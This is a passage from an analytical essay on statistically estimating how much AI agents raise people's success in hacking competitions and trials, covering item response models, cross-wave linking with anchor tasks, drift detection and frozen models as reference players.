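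The peak looks smaller in log-odds. The company gives no solve rates for medium and hard tasks, but we can bound the gaps if we treat each ratio as describing one typical task. The gap in log-odds is smallest when both solve rates are tiny. It is then about equal to the logarithm of the ratio, which is 1.36 for medium tasks and 1.09 for hard ones. If human-only teams solved these tasks no more often than the easy ones, the gaps are at most 1.56 and 1.22. The lead would then be between about 1.1 and 1.6 logits at all four difficulty levels.

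Some of the remaining variation may come from the choice of tasks. If the 36 tasks were split evenly, each difficulty level had nine. If the AI teams' lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average leads at two levels would typically differ by about 0.24 logits by chance, which is the same as the difference between the very easy and easy tasks.

None of these gaps is a causal effect of AI, because teams chose whether to bring agents. They also compare whole groups, which understates the gap between a typical AI team and a typical human-only team. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 logit within each group, the gaps of 1.15 and 1.39 become about 1.3 and 1.6. With a standard deviation of 2, they become about 1.8 and 2.1.

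The difficulty levels also describe tasks rather than people, and teams of every skill level could attempt the medium tasks. A large lead on them shows that AI teams did especially well on that kind of task, but not that AI is especially useful to people of middling skill. Hack The Box nevertheless recommends giving AI to mid-career analysts first, saying that medium tasks are "exactly where mid-career analysts operate."

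### Easy tasks or novice players?

Confusing the two is easy even in a randomised trial. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, show that a treatment that works best on easy questions can produce the same total scores as one that works best for weak students. Their smallest example has three people and three questions. A hacking version has tasks of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 and players of ability −1, 0 and 1, and there are two possible explanations for the results:

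- AI helps most with easy tasks. It adds 2 logits on the easiest task, 1 on the middle one and nothing on the hardest, whoever is playing.
- AI helps novices most. It adds the same amount on every task, but that amount is 0.99 logits for the weakest player, 0.74 for the middle one and 0.49 for the strongest.

The table gives the expected number of solved tasks.

| Ability | Without AI | With AI that helps most with easy tasks | With AI that helps novices most |
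|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.36 |

No realistic trial could tell the last two columns apart. Novices seem to gain more in the first case because they often fail the easy task without AI, while experts already solve it. If AI helped most with hard tasks instead, experts would seem to gain more.

If AI helps novices on every task, it could bring them closer to attacks that only experts can carry out now, but if it helps only with easy tasks, novices will still fail at the hard ones. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. If those were also the easiest questions, the result fits either explanation.

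Gilbert and colleagues show that replacing total scores with abilities from an item response model does not remove the confusion if the model assumes the same treatment effect on every question. An analyst who added only λ to the Rasch model would estimate a negative λ in both cases.

The results for each task do reveal the difference. With AI that helps most with easy tasks, the weakest player has an 88% chance on the easiest task and 12% on the hardest. With AI that helps novices most, the chances are 73% and 27%. The analyst can therefore combine λ with the task-specific uplift ζ:

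log-odds of solving = θ + (δ + λθ + ζ)A − b

The model also estimates the correlation between ζ and the task's difficulty. If AI simply helps more with easy tasks, this correlation is negative and λ should be close to zero.

Gilbert and colleagues tried this on a reading programme with 2,174 pupils and a 20-question test. When their model included only the equivalent of λ, stronger pupils seemed to gain more (estimate 0.08, standard error 0.04, statistically significant). When the model also let the effect vary between questions, the estimate fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The programme had worked best on the hardest questions, with a correlation of −0.74 between a question's easiness and the size of the effect.

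They conclude that the questions explain any apparent difference between pupils. That seems a little too strong. The estimate fell by only a quarter and its standard error did not change, so some difference between pupils may remain. The evidence that the effect varied between questions is much better, because the larger model fitted the results far more closely.

The explanations would be harder to separate in most hacking studies. With 20 tasks, even an analyst who knew the exact uplift on each one could be wrong about the correlation by about 0.45 in either direction, because it rests on only 20 points. An analyst could not estimate it at all from a trial that reports completion rates for three attack chains. In an analysis of antidepressant trials, Gilbert and colleagues warn that such a correlation can create an identification problem there too, so the difficulty is not limited to education.

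### Is the model wrong when uplift varies?

A model may get even the average effect wrong if individual effects differ, as *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* found with Stoetzer and colleagues' model. That model assumes that the treatment affects everyone equally and that ability is equally spread out with and without the treatment.

In the simulation, untreated ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each person answers five questions with 13 possible levels. The model recovers the true effect when the treatment adds exactly 2 to everyone's ability, but not when the treatment adds 2 plus a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

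*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* calls this variation "mild", but it is as large as the original variation in ability. Individual gains would mostly lie between 0 and 4, and about one person in forty would do worse with AI. If uplift varies less than this in hacking, the bias should be smaller.

Part of the bias probably comes from the unit of measurement. Stoetzer and colleagues' model sets the standard deviation of ability within each group to 1. When gains vary as they do in the simulation, the true standard deviation is 1 in the untreated group but about 1.41 in the treated group, and a single value for both would be about 1.22. An effect of 2 would then be estimated as 2 divided by 1.22, or about 1.63, even if nothing else went wrong. The Rasch model avoids this because its unit comes from the tasks, not from the spread of ability. Fitting it with one spread for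 both groups can still bias the estimate, but on a task of difficulty 0, the estimate would be about 1.9 instead of 2.

The objection is therefore strong against a model with a constant effect, but much weaker against item response models in general. An analyst can let uplift vary with ability, give the groups with and without AI different spreads of ability, or estimate a separate ability for working with AI. Each addition needs more data. Gains in this simulation were unrelated to ability, so letting uplift vary with ability would not capture their variation, but a separate spread for people with AI would.

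*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* proposes a linear model instead. Researchers add up several yes-or-no results to make a score, use two or more such scores as measures of the same ability, and compare the groups' averages. The model lets individual effects vary in any way, but it assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

That assumption is reasonable for estimating an average effect if nobody is near the top or bottom of the range, but it is less suitable for comparing novices with experts. On 20 tasks with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 adds about 3.7 solved tasks, while a rise from 2 to 3 adds only about 1.8. Under a linear model, the better player would appear to have gained half as much, although both gained 1 logit.

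### A second ability for working with AI

Riedl and Weidmann give each of the 667 people in their model a separate ability for working with AI, κ (kappa), alongside θ. Uplift is the difference between κ and θ, apart from a constant that depends on the AI model. They therefore do not assume that uplift follows from ability by a fixed rule.

Participants' abilities varied much less with AI than without it. The variance was 1.39 alone and 0.58 with AI, so the standard deviation fell from about 1.18 to 0.76 logits. The people who did best alone also tended to do best with AI, but the correlation was only 0.34 in the full sample. It was 0.64 in a smaller group who had answered more questions alone.

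These figures imply that λ is about −0.78. If two people's abilities differ by 1 logit without AI, they differ by about 0.22 logits on average with AI, which is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations (0.34 × 0.76/1.18). A second model, which also accounts for how well the AI does on each question by itself, gives a difference of 0.46 logits, with a plausible range from 0.24 to 0.77, so λ would be about −0.54. By both estimates, less able people gained considerably more from AI but usually remained behind.

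Riedl and Weidmann warn that the pattern is partly a ceiling effect, because people who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve. The problem that Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues describe is less of a concern here, because AI gave the largest gains on the hardest questions. That would make more able people seem to benefit more, but the study found that less able people did.

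With only θ and λ, everyone of the same ability has the same uplift. Adding a second ability, for using AI, lets their uplift differ. In Riedl and Weidmann's results, people who were equally good alone still differed in how well they did with AI, with a standard deviation of about 0.72 logits. Someone 1 logit below average would gain about 0.8 logits more than the average person, but some people at that level would gain much more than that, and others would gain less than the average person. The uplift for novices is therefore an average over people who use AI well and people who use it badly. It will rise if novices learn to use AI better, even if neither the AI nor their hacking skill changes.

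Taken literally, the same figures imply that individual uplift has a standard deviation of about 1.2 logits. If the average uplift is about 1.1 logits, roughly one person in six would do worse with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found nobody whose expected gain was clearly negative. But they had only about three answers from each person working alone, so they could hardly have identified such a person with confidence.

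The skills that help someone work with AI may differ from those that help them work alone. Riedl and Weidmann used AI models to rate how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings got better responses from the AI and did better with it, but their ability when working alone did not predict the quality of the responses. The link held after adjusting for the length and readability of the messages. Because nobody assigned people to write in a particular way, it might still reflect something else about them.

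Skill with AI also mattered more on questions that the AI tended to get right, while the benefit of ability alone was no greater on those questions. Users can still affect the result when the AI is strong, because they can ignore a correct answer or fail to ask for it.

These results come from short multiple-choice questions and two fairly weak AI models, so the numbers may not apply to hacking. But hacking studies should at least test for a second ability, which requires results from the same people with and without AI.

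### When the agent needs no help

Riedl and Weidmann's participants contributed to the answers, but newer agents can complete some hacking tasks without any human contribution, as one did with the RAND trial's tasks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reported the same for a much harder exercise. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

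OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As well as applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

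The institute tested the models without people, so the result does not measure uplift. But it shows that a person's ability might predict little about their success once they have such an agent. Suppose the agent has some chance of solving the task alone, and the person takes over only if it fails, with their usual chance of success. The table compares a novice who has a 12% chance of solving the task unaided with an expert who has an 88% chance.

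| Agent's chance alone | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 88% | 76 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 56% | 94% | 38 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 91% | 99% | 8 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The difference between the novice and the expert almost disappears in percentage points, but half of it remains in log-odds because the expert still completes most of the few tasks the agent fails. A trial could hardly detect this remaining difference. With 20 tasks and an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks, the novice would fail about 0.2 tasks on average and the expert about 0.02. If people merely submit what the agent produces, the difference is zero on both scales, λ is −1, and AI helps novices more only because they started lower.

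The agent's 12 successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. At that rate, the agent would sometimes fail, and a capable person could turn some of those failures into successes. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide little evidence of how much success varies between networks.

The test conditions also left out obstacles that might take human skill to overcome. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Someone using the public version would have to deal with refusals, which gave people new to AI by far the most trouble in the university CTF that IBM and William & Mary studied.

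Human ability may therefore still predict who succeeds against active defenders, or who notices that an agent has gone wrong. To find out, researchers would have to include both situations in their trials. If they keep using tasks that agents finish alone, the results will mainly reflect who had access to an agent.

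## How can results be compared when tasks, players and AI tools change between waves?

Analysts can compare two waves (rounds of a competition or trial) only if the waves have something in common, such as tasks or players. To measure how much AI helps, they also need some attempts without AI in each wave. Otherwise, a rise in scores could come from easier tasks, more skilled players, better AI or leaked solutions, and analysts can't tell how much each contributed.

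### Four causes of one rise

In Hack The Box's yearly contest for corporate security teams, two teams solved every task in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 in 2026. But Hack The Box acknowledges that the number and mix of tasks, the players, their preparation and their tools all changed between contests. Help Net Security points out that the effects of these changes can't be separated using the data.

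The two measures also changed most in different years. Four-fifths of the fall in solving time came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all of the rise in full clears came a year later. AI improved in both years, so it may have contributed to both changes, but neither measure tracks AI progress closely.

The number of teams that solve every task depends heavily on the set of tasks. A team with a 95% chance on each of 40 tasks has a 13% chance of solving them all, if its successes are independent. That chance rises to 21% with 30 such tasks, or to 45% with 40 tasks and a 98% chance on each. Leaving out a single task that almost nobody can solve could raise the number of teams that solve everything from three to 15.

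Registered AI agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026, so their own solves explain little of the faster solving. Even if those were the fastest solves, removing them would move the median only to the current 52nd percentile. But players may also have used AI through their own accounts, and Hack The Box has no count of that.

In the item response model, a player's log-odds of solving a task are θ + δA − b. The solve rate can rise because of higher ability (θ), greater uplift (δ), more players with AI (A = 1) or lower difficulty (b). A leaked solution makes the task easier for anyone who has seen it. The table shows which results would improve if only one of these changed.

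| What changed | Unassisted people on repeated tasks | AI users on repeated tasks | Unassisted people on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks are easier | Same | Same | Better |
| Players are abler | Better | Better | Better |
| AI is better | Same | Better | Same |
| One old solution leaked | Better on that task | Better on that task | Same |

Most competitions publish results only for new tasks, with assisted and unassisted players mixed together. Those results would improve in any of the first three cases.

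### Six years of picoCTF

Kearns and colleagues had picoCTF results from 2021 to 2026 but no direct record of who used AI, so they infer its use from a sudden change in 2026. Players solved 5–7% of hard tasks in earlier years and more than 18% in 2026, a rise of 1.1 to 1.4 logits. The median time before anyone solved a hard task fell from between 40 and 340 minutes to 5 minutes. Teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of the hard tasks in earlier years, with no steady trend, and all of them in 2026.

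The timing fits well with AI having raised the scores. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that players widely noticed a sudden improvement in AI performance around January and February 2026. Kearns and colleagues published their analysis that April. Better teaching would probably have raised scores more gradually.

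Their arguments against other explanations vary in strength. They rule out the possibility that the tasks got easier. Their reasons are that the 2026 tasks were as complex in design as earlier ones, and that similar vulnerabilities had once taken days to solve. This argument relies on expert judgement rather than measurement. The organisers could test it by asking people to attempt a random mixture of hard tasks from 2025 and 2026 without AI.

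The argument that leaks don't explain the 2026 solves is stronger. Leaked solutions usually produce late clusters of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 players began solving new tasks as soon as the contest opened. This is convincing for the first solves, but solutions could have spread during the remaining ten days. Some players' agents submitted false flags from websites that claimed to have the answers, so a real leak might have spread quickly.

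Kearns and colleagues also argue that an influx of more skilled players would have raised everyone's performance uniformly, whereas newcomers did much better and returning players improved less. Among people whose second contest came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. But this pattern does not rule out a more skilled field, because returning players can improve and still fall in the ranking when more skilled newcomers arrive.

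When the earlier group of returning players moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, an expanded beginners' track may also have given them more people to overtake. Kearns and colleagues write in a summary that the gap remains after controlling for time on the platform, but this control solves neither problem. They also found that the later group of returning players improved less on hard tasks, which is harder to explain by a change in rankings.

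AI is the most plausible main cause of the jump in 2026, but the rise of 1.1 to 1.4 logits is not an estimate of uplift. If AI caused the whole rise and only half of the players used AI, those players' solve rate would have risen from about 6% to 30%, or by 1.9 logits.

### Joining two waves

Anchor tasks appear in both waves. Suppose the 100 AI users in the invented competition all played a year earlier without AI, and their ability has not changed since. The 100 non-users are newcomers. On the new tasks, the AI users lead by 1.8 logits, of which 0.8 is skill and 1.0 is uplift, but the analyst does not know the split. Three tasks from the earlier wave reappear, and the newcomers attempt them without AI.

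The analyst estimates the anchors' difficulties separately in each wave, setting zero at the average ability of the people who attempted them unassisted. If the newcomers are less able than last year's players, every anchor except task C, whose solution has leaked, should seem harder by the same amount, apart from chance.

| Anchor | Difficulty in wave 1 | Difficulty in wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
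| A | −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| C (leaked) | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

Without the leak, C would have had a difficulty of about 2.3 logits for the newcomers. It looks 1.5 logits easier, which would happen if about a quarter of the newcomers had seen the solution.

The simplest way to join the scales is mean/mean linking, which *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (2021) describes:

link = average anchor difficulty in wave 2 − average anchor difficulty in wave 1

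Here the link estimates how much abler the returning players are than the newcomers. Subtracting it from the 1.8-logit lead gives the uplift.

| Anchors used | Estimated skill gap | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C only | −0.7 | 2.5 |

Keeping the leaked anchor raises the uplift estimate by half a logit. The newcomers look more skilled than they are, so the analyst attributes too little of the AI users' lead to skill.

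*Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* compared four linking methods in simulations of 25-question tests with three to nine anchor questions. Three methods that estimate each test's difficulties separately performed about equally well. The fourth, which estimates all tests together, produced a solution in only about half of the runs. A common rule is that anchors should make up 20% of the test, or four tasks out of 20. The simulations suggest using more if some tasks separate strong and weak players more sharply than others.

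Returning players can also link two waves, even if no tasks are repeated. Suppose the same people, working without AI both times, do 0.5 logits better in the second wave. The new tasks may be 0.5 logits easier, or the players may have learned something, which is likely in a contest for students. Giving returning players the old tasks again would not show which explanation is right, because they may remember the solutions. For this reason, newcomers attempt the anchors in the example.

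Linking is unnecessary if AI users and non-users both played in both waves and everyone attempted the same tasks within each wave. A first wave without AI then serves as a baseline test, and a change in the tasks cancels out when the two groups are compared, provided it does not favour one of them.

### Finding the anchor that has drifted

An anchor drifts when its difficulty changes between waves. In the example, A and B became harder by similar amounts and C became easier, so C is the most likely to have drifted. With 100 unassisted people in each wave, each change in difficulty has a standard error of about 0.35 logits. The gap between C's change and the average of the other two is 1.5 logits, about three and a half times its standard error.

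Wallin and Huang explain that such a gap shows that two tasks changed relative to each other, but not which one changed. C may have been sound, and A and B may both have become 1.5 logits harder, for example because of faulty servers. So the organisers have to check for published solutions and technical faults. If all three solutions had leaked equally, the anchors would agree perfectly and the estimated uplift would be 1.5 logits too high.

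Exam boards look for drift by measuring displacement. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2013), in *How much item drift is too much?*, define this as the difference between the difficulty assigned to an anchor and the difficulty that the new results would give it. Two American medical boards remove anchors displaced by at least 0.6 logits. After linking with all three anchors, the displacements in the example are:

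- A: 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6
- B: 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4
- C: −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0

The 0.6 rule would remove A as well as C, although A is sound. A seems to have become harder only because C pulled the average down. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* warns that part of the apparent drift in opposite directions is an artefact of how analysts calculate displacement. Removing the most displaced anchor and then recalculating is safer. Without C, the displacements of A and B are +0.1 and −0.1.

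According to *Displacement measures*, dropping a bad anchor moves people's estimated abilities by roughly the anchor's displacement divided by the number of anchors left. For C, that is 1.0/2, or 0.5 logits, which matches the change in estimated uplift.

Thresholds from professional exams work poorly in small hacking trials. With 100 people in each wave, chance alone would put a sound anchor at least 0.6 logits away from the average of two others about one time in six. O'Neill and colleagues report that one board flags 5–15% of anchors in its largest exams but 10–30% in its smaller ones, and some of that difference is probably noise. LanguageCert's *From displacement to stability* cites a rule that also requires the displacement to exceed the task's standard error. For a small trial, two standard errors would be a more sensible minimum.

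Small drifts will usually go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.5 logits in one of three anchors, the organisers would need about 600 unassisted people in each wave. Missing that drift would change the uplift estimate by only about 0.17 logits. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) estimates that tracking a much slower drift, of 0.05 logits per period, takes on the order of 100,000 answers to each question.

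Relying on one anchor is riskier. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam. When the analysts used one question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. With a better anchor, only three differed substantially.

Automatic rules for removing anchors involve a trade-off. Manna and Gu (2019), in *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model*, simulated five years of exams and compared four methods. The one that differed most from the others removed a large share of the anchors but seemed to give the most stable results from year to year, especially with large samples. Steedle (2022), in *Finding Stability*, judged five methods by the errors they caused in final scores. Two kept errors low while removing few anchors, which matters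 for a contest that has only three.

The uplift estimate should also include the uncertainty in the link. With A and B as the only anchors, the link has a standard error of about 0.25 logits. The AI users' measured lead has its own standard error of about 0.16, and the two combine to about 0.3. The 95% range for an uplift of 1.0 is then about 0.4 to 1.6. Ten sound anchors would reduce the combined error to about 0.2.

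Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, show how to carry this uncertainty through a Bayesian analysis. They analysed four quarters of the Duolingo English Test separately, then repeated the linking 200 times for each quarter. Each repetition used a different plausible set of difficulties, so the variation between links became part of the uncertainty in the final estimates. Their method also gives less weight to anchors that disagree with the rest. Each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, but the same approach works for a hacking trial, where the link is much less certain and ignoring its error does more harm.

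### Why anchors need unassisted attempts

A task can stay equally hard for people working alone while becoming much easier with AI. In the model, the task's difficulty b stays the same and its uplift increases. If the analyst estimates the anchor's difficulty from assisted attempts, an improvement in AI looks like a change in the task or in the players.

Suppose everyone in the second wave has AI and does 1 logit better on the anchor tasks than equally skilled people did without AI in the first wave. An analyst who holds the anchors' difficulties fixed will conclude that players have become 1 logit more able, and one who lets them vary could conclude that the tasks have become 1 logit easier. Both would fail to attribute the improvement to AI. Self-selected AI use causes the same identification problem between groups.

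Mixing assisted and unassisted attempts can also distort the comparison, because anchors are old tasks and AI models may have learned their solutions. Macaulay and colleagues observe that tasks stop being resistant to AI once someone publishes an explanation of the solution. Suppose AI gives an uplift of 1 logit on the new tasks but 2 on all three anchors, while the anchors stay equally hard for unassisted people. If half of the attempts used AI and the analyst ignores this difference, the anchors will seem roughly 0.5 logits easier than they are for unassisted people. The estimated skill gap then falls from 0.8 to about 0.3, and the estimated uplift on the new tasks rises from 1.0 to about 1.5.

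This has the same effect as the leak of task C, but the analyst can't detect it by checking the anchors against one another, because the difficulties of all three changed together. The analyst has to compare how difficult the anchors are for people with and without AI. Using only unassisted attempts avoids the problem if nobody cheats.

In every wave, organisers therefore need a group to attempt the anchors under supervision and without AI. They could mix the anchors into a longer set, so that participants don't know which tasks will be reused, and keep the solutions private. Players in open contests often publish solutions anyway, so the anchors may have to come from a separate, private test.

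### Frozen AI models as reference players

A frozen AI model is a fixed version that researchers keep and run again in later waves. Unlike a person, it doesn't learn between waves. If the same model, with the same tools, instructions and time limit, solves a larger share of the tasks in the second wave than in the first, the second wave's tasks are easier for that model.

Researchers already link AI benchmarks from different years in a similar way. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 model versions on one scale using 40 benchmarks. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 of them, from 2024 to 2026, which helps connect older benchmarks to newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines overall benchmark scores into a long record of AI progress, without needing the result for each question.

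When the best models solve nearly every task on a benchmark, harder tasks are needed to extend the scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates models' abilities only from questions that the strongest earlier models have not mastered. It keeps the questions' difficulties fixed so that results from different half-years remain comparable. A hacking contest would likewise need several frozen models of different strengths, because a model that solves every task or none gives little information about whether the tasks changed.

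Suppose a frozen agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts in the first wave and 62% in the second, where the tasks are all new. The second wave's tasks are then about 0.5 logits easier for the agent. If unassisted people's results improved by 0.8 logits, attributing 0.5 of that to easier tasks and 0.3 to more skilled players assumes that the tasks became easier for people by the same amount as for the agent.

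If a contest replaced some reverse-engineering tasks with logic puzzles, it might become easier for a frozen agent but harder for people. Even without a deliberate change, the choice of tasks adds noise. If the difference between a task's difficulty for people and for the agent has a standard deviation of 1 logit across tasks, then with 20 new tasks in each wave the comparison has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. The apparent improvement of 0.3 logits in human ability could easily be due to chance. Running the agent more often would not reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

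Frozen models therefore cannot anchor human ability on their own, but they are useful alongside human anchors. If an old task suddenly becomes easier for people but not for a frozen model without internet access, a leaked solution is a more likely cause than a change to the task, because the model cannot have learned from a solution published after its training ended.

Researchers can also give participants a frozen model to use. In each wave, they could randomly assign some participants to work without AI, some with last year's model and some with the newest one. The difference between the last two groups would show how much changing the model affects results for people of similar skill on the same tasks.

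An AI model can change while its product name stays the same. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, tracked versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark. The model's estimated score rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. To use the same model in every wave, researchers need a dated version that the company promises to keep, or a model they can download and store.

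### RAND's retest

RAND removed one source of uncertainty by retesting with the same tasks. Sperisen and colleagues used the agent Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each task in under an hour, including the harder attack chains that people with 2025 chatbots had failed to solve, and the total cost was less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process froze.

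Easier tasks can't explain this, and more skilled players can't either, because people contributed so little. The retest is therefore much better evidence of AI progress than the rise in full clears at Hack The Box. But it doesn't show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from letting the AI run commands itself, because both changed at once. Running the older models in the same agent software would separate the two effects.

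In one case during the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had left on a target system, which saved it time and money. This leak may have made some later attempts look faster and cheaper than they would have been on a clean system, but it cannot explain the earlier model's progress. Researchers can prevent such leaks by restoring every target to its original state before each attempt.

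The retest does not measure uplift because it had no new group working without AI. The original trial's unassisted group is a reasonable substitute if similar people would still struggle with these tasks today. The difference on the harder chains would then be close to 100 percentage points. But if each of the three chains counts as one attempt, three successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. Repeated runs would make the result more precise.

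The tasks might still work as anchors for people without AI, as long as the solutions stay private.

### AI that changes during a wave

AI can also change within a single wave. Aguirre and colleagues list five models for the original RAND trial. An average over several models may not describe any of them. For example, if half of the participants had a model that added 0.5 logits and half had one that added 1.5, the average uplift would be about 1.0, which matches neither model.

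The analyst can instead give each version its own uplift:

log-odds of solving = θ + δᵥA − b

where δᵥ is the uplift from version v. This requires a record of which version each person used on each task. It also makes the estimates less precise. If 80 people with AI are split evenly among five models and compared with 80 people without AI, the standard error for one model is about 0.3 logits, compared with 0.18 for the average over all of them.

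If the AI tool is updated during a trial, researchers should compare people with and without AI who took part at the same time. Randomly assigning AI access within each week keeps that comparison fair, even if more skilled people join later. Comparing the old version with the new one is less reliable because different people used them. Randomly assigning people to one version or the other would solve this, but only while both remain available.

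### Letting ability change over time

The example with three anchors assumed that the returning players' ability had not changed in a year. If they had improved by 0.3 logits without AI, the estimated uplift would be 1.3 instead of 1.0. If they had relied on AI and lost 0.2 logits of their own skill, the estimate would be 0.8.

Truong and colleagues describe several ways to model changing ability. The simplest is a straight line, in which each person improves at a steady rate. A random walk allows ability to rise or fall by an unpredictable amount between waves:

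ability in the next wave = ability in this wave + random change

Old results get less weight because ability may have changed since. Suppose a 20-task contest measures someone's ability to within about 0.5 logits, and ability typically changes by 0.5 logits a year in either direction. The result then predicts their ability a year later to within about 0.7 logits. After three years, the error is about 1 logit, which is no better than guessing that the person is average in a population with a standard deviation of 1.

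Other models allow smooth curves or sudden jumps. The Elo system, best known from chess, is easier to calculate. It raises a player's rating after an unexpected success and lowers it after an unexpected failure. Truong and colleagues report that researchers fitted five such models to more than 3 million attempts at programming problems, made by 3,286 students over six weeks. A yearly contest gives so few measurements that a complicated curve would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. With two waves, the analyst can estimate the total change but not how it unfolded.

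None of these models can by itself separate the effect of learning from the effect of AI. For someone who always uses AI, they estimate ability and uplift combined, so a sudden jump might mean that the person learned a new technique or installed a better agent. Truong and colleagues discuss a similar problem with learning during and between tests, and suggest, among other things, including questions without feedback. Similarly, returning players could attempt a few unfamiliar tasks without AI in every wave. If the returning players in the example did 0.3 logits better on these tasks than their old results predicted, the analyst could subtract that from the estimate of 1.3 to recover the true uplift of 1.0.
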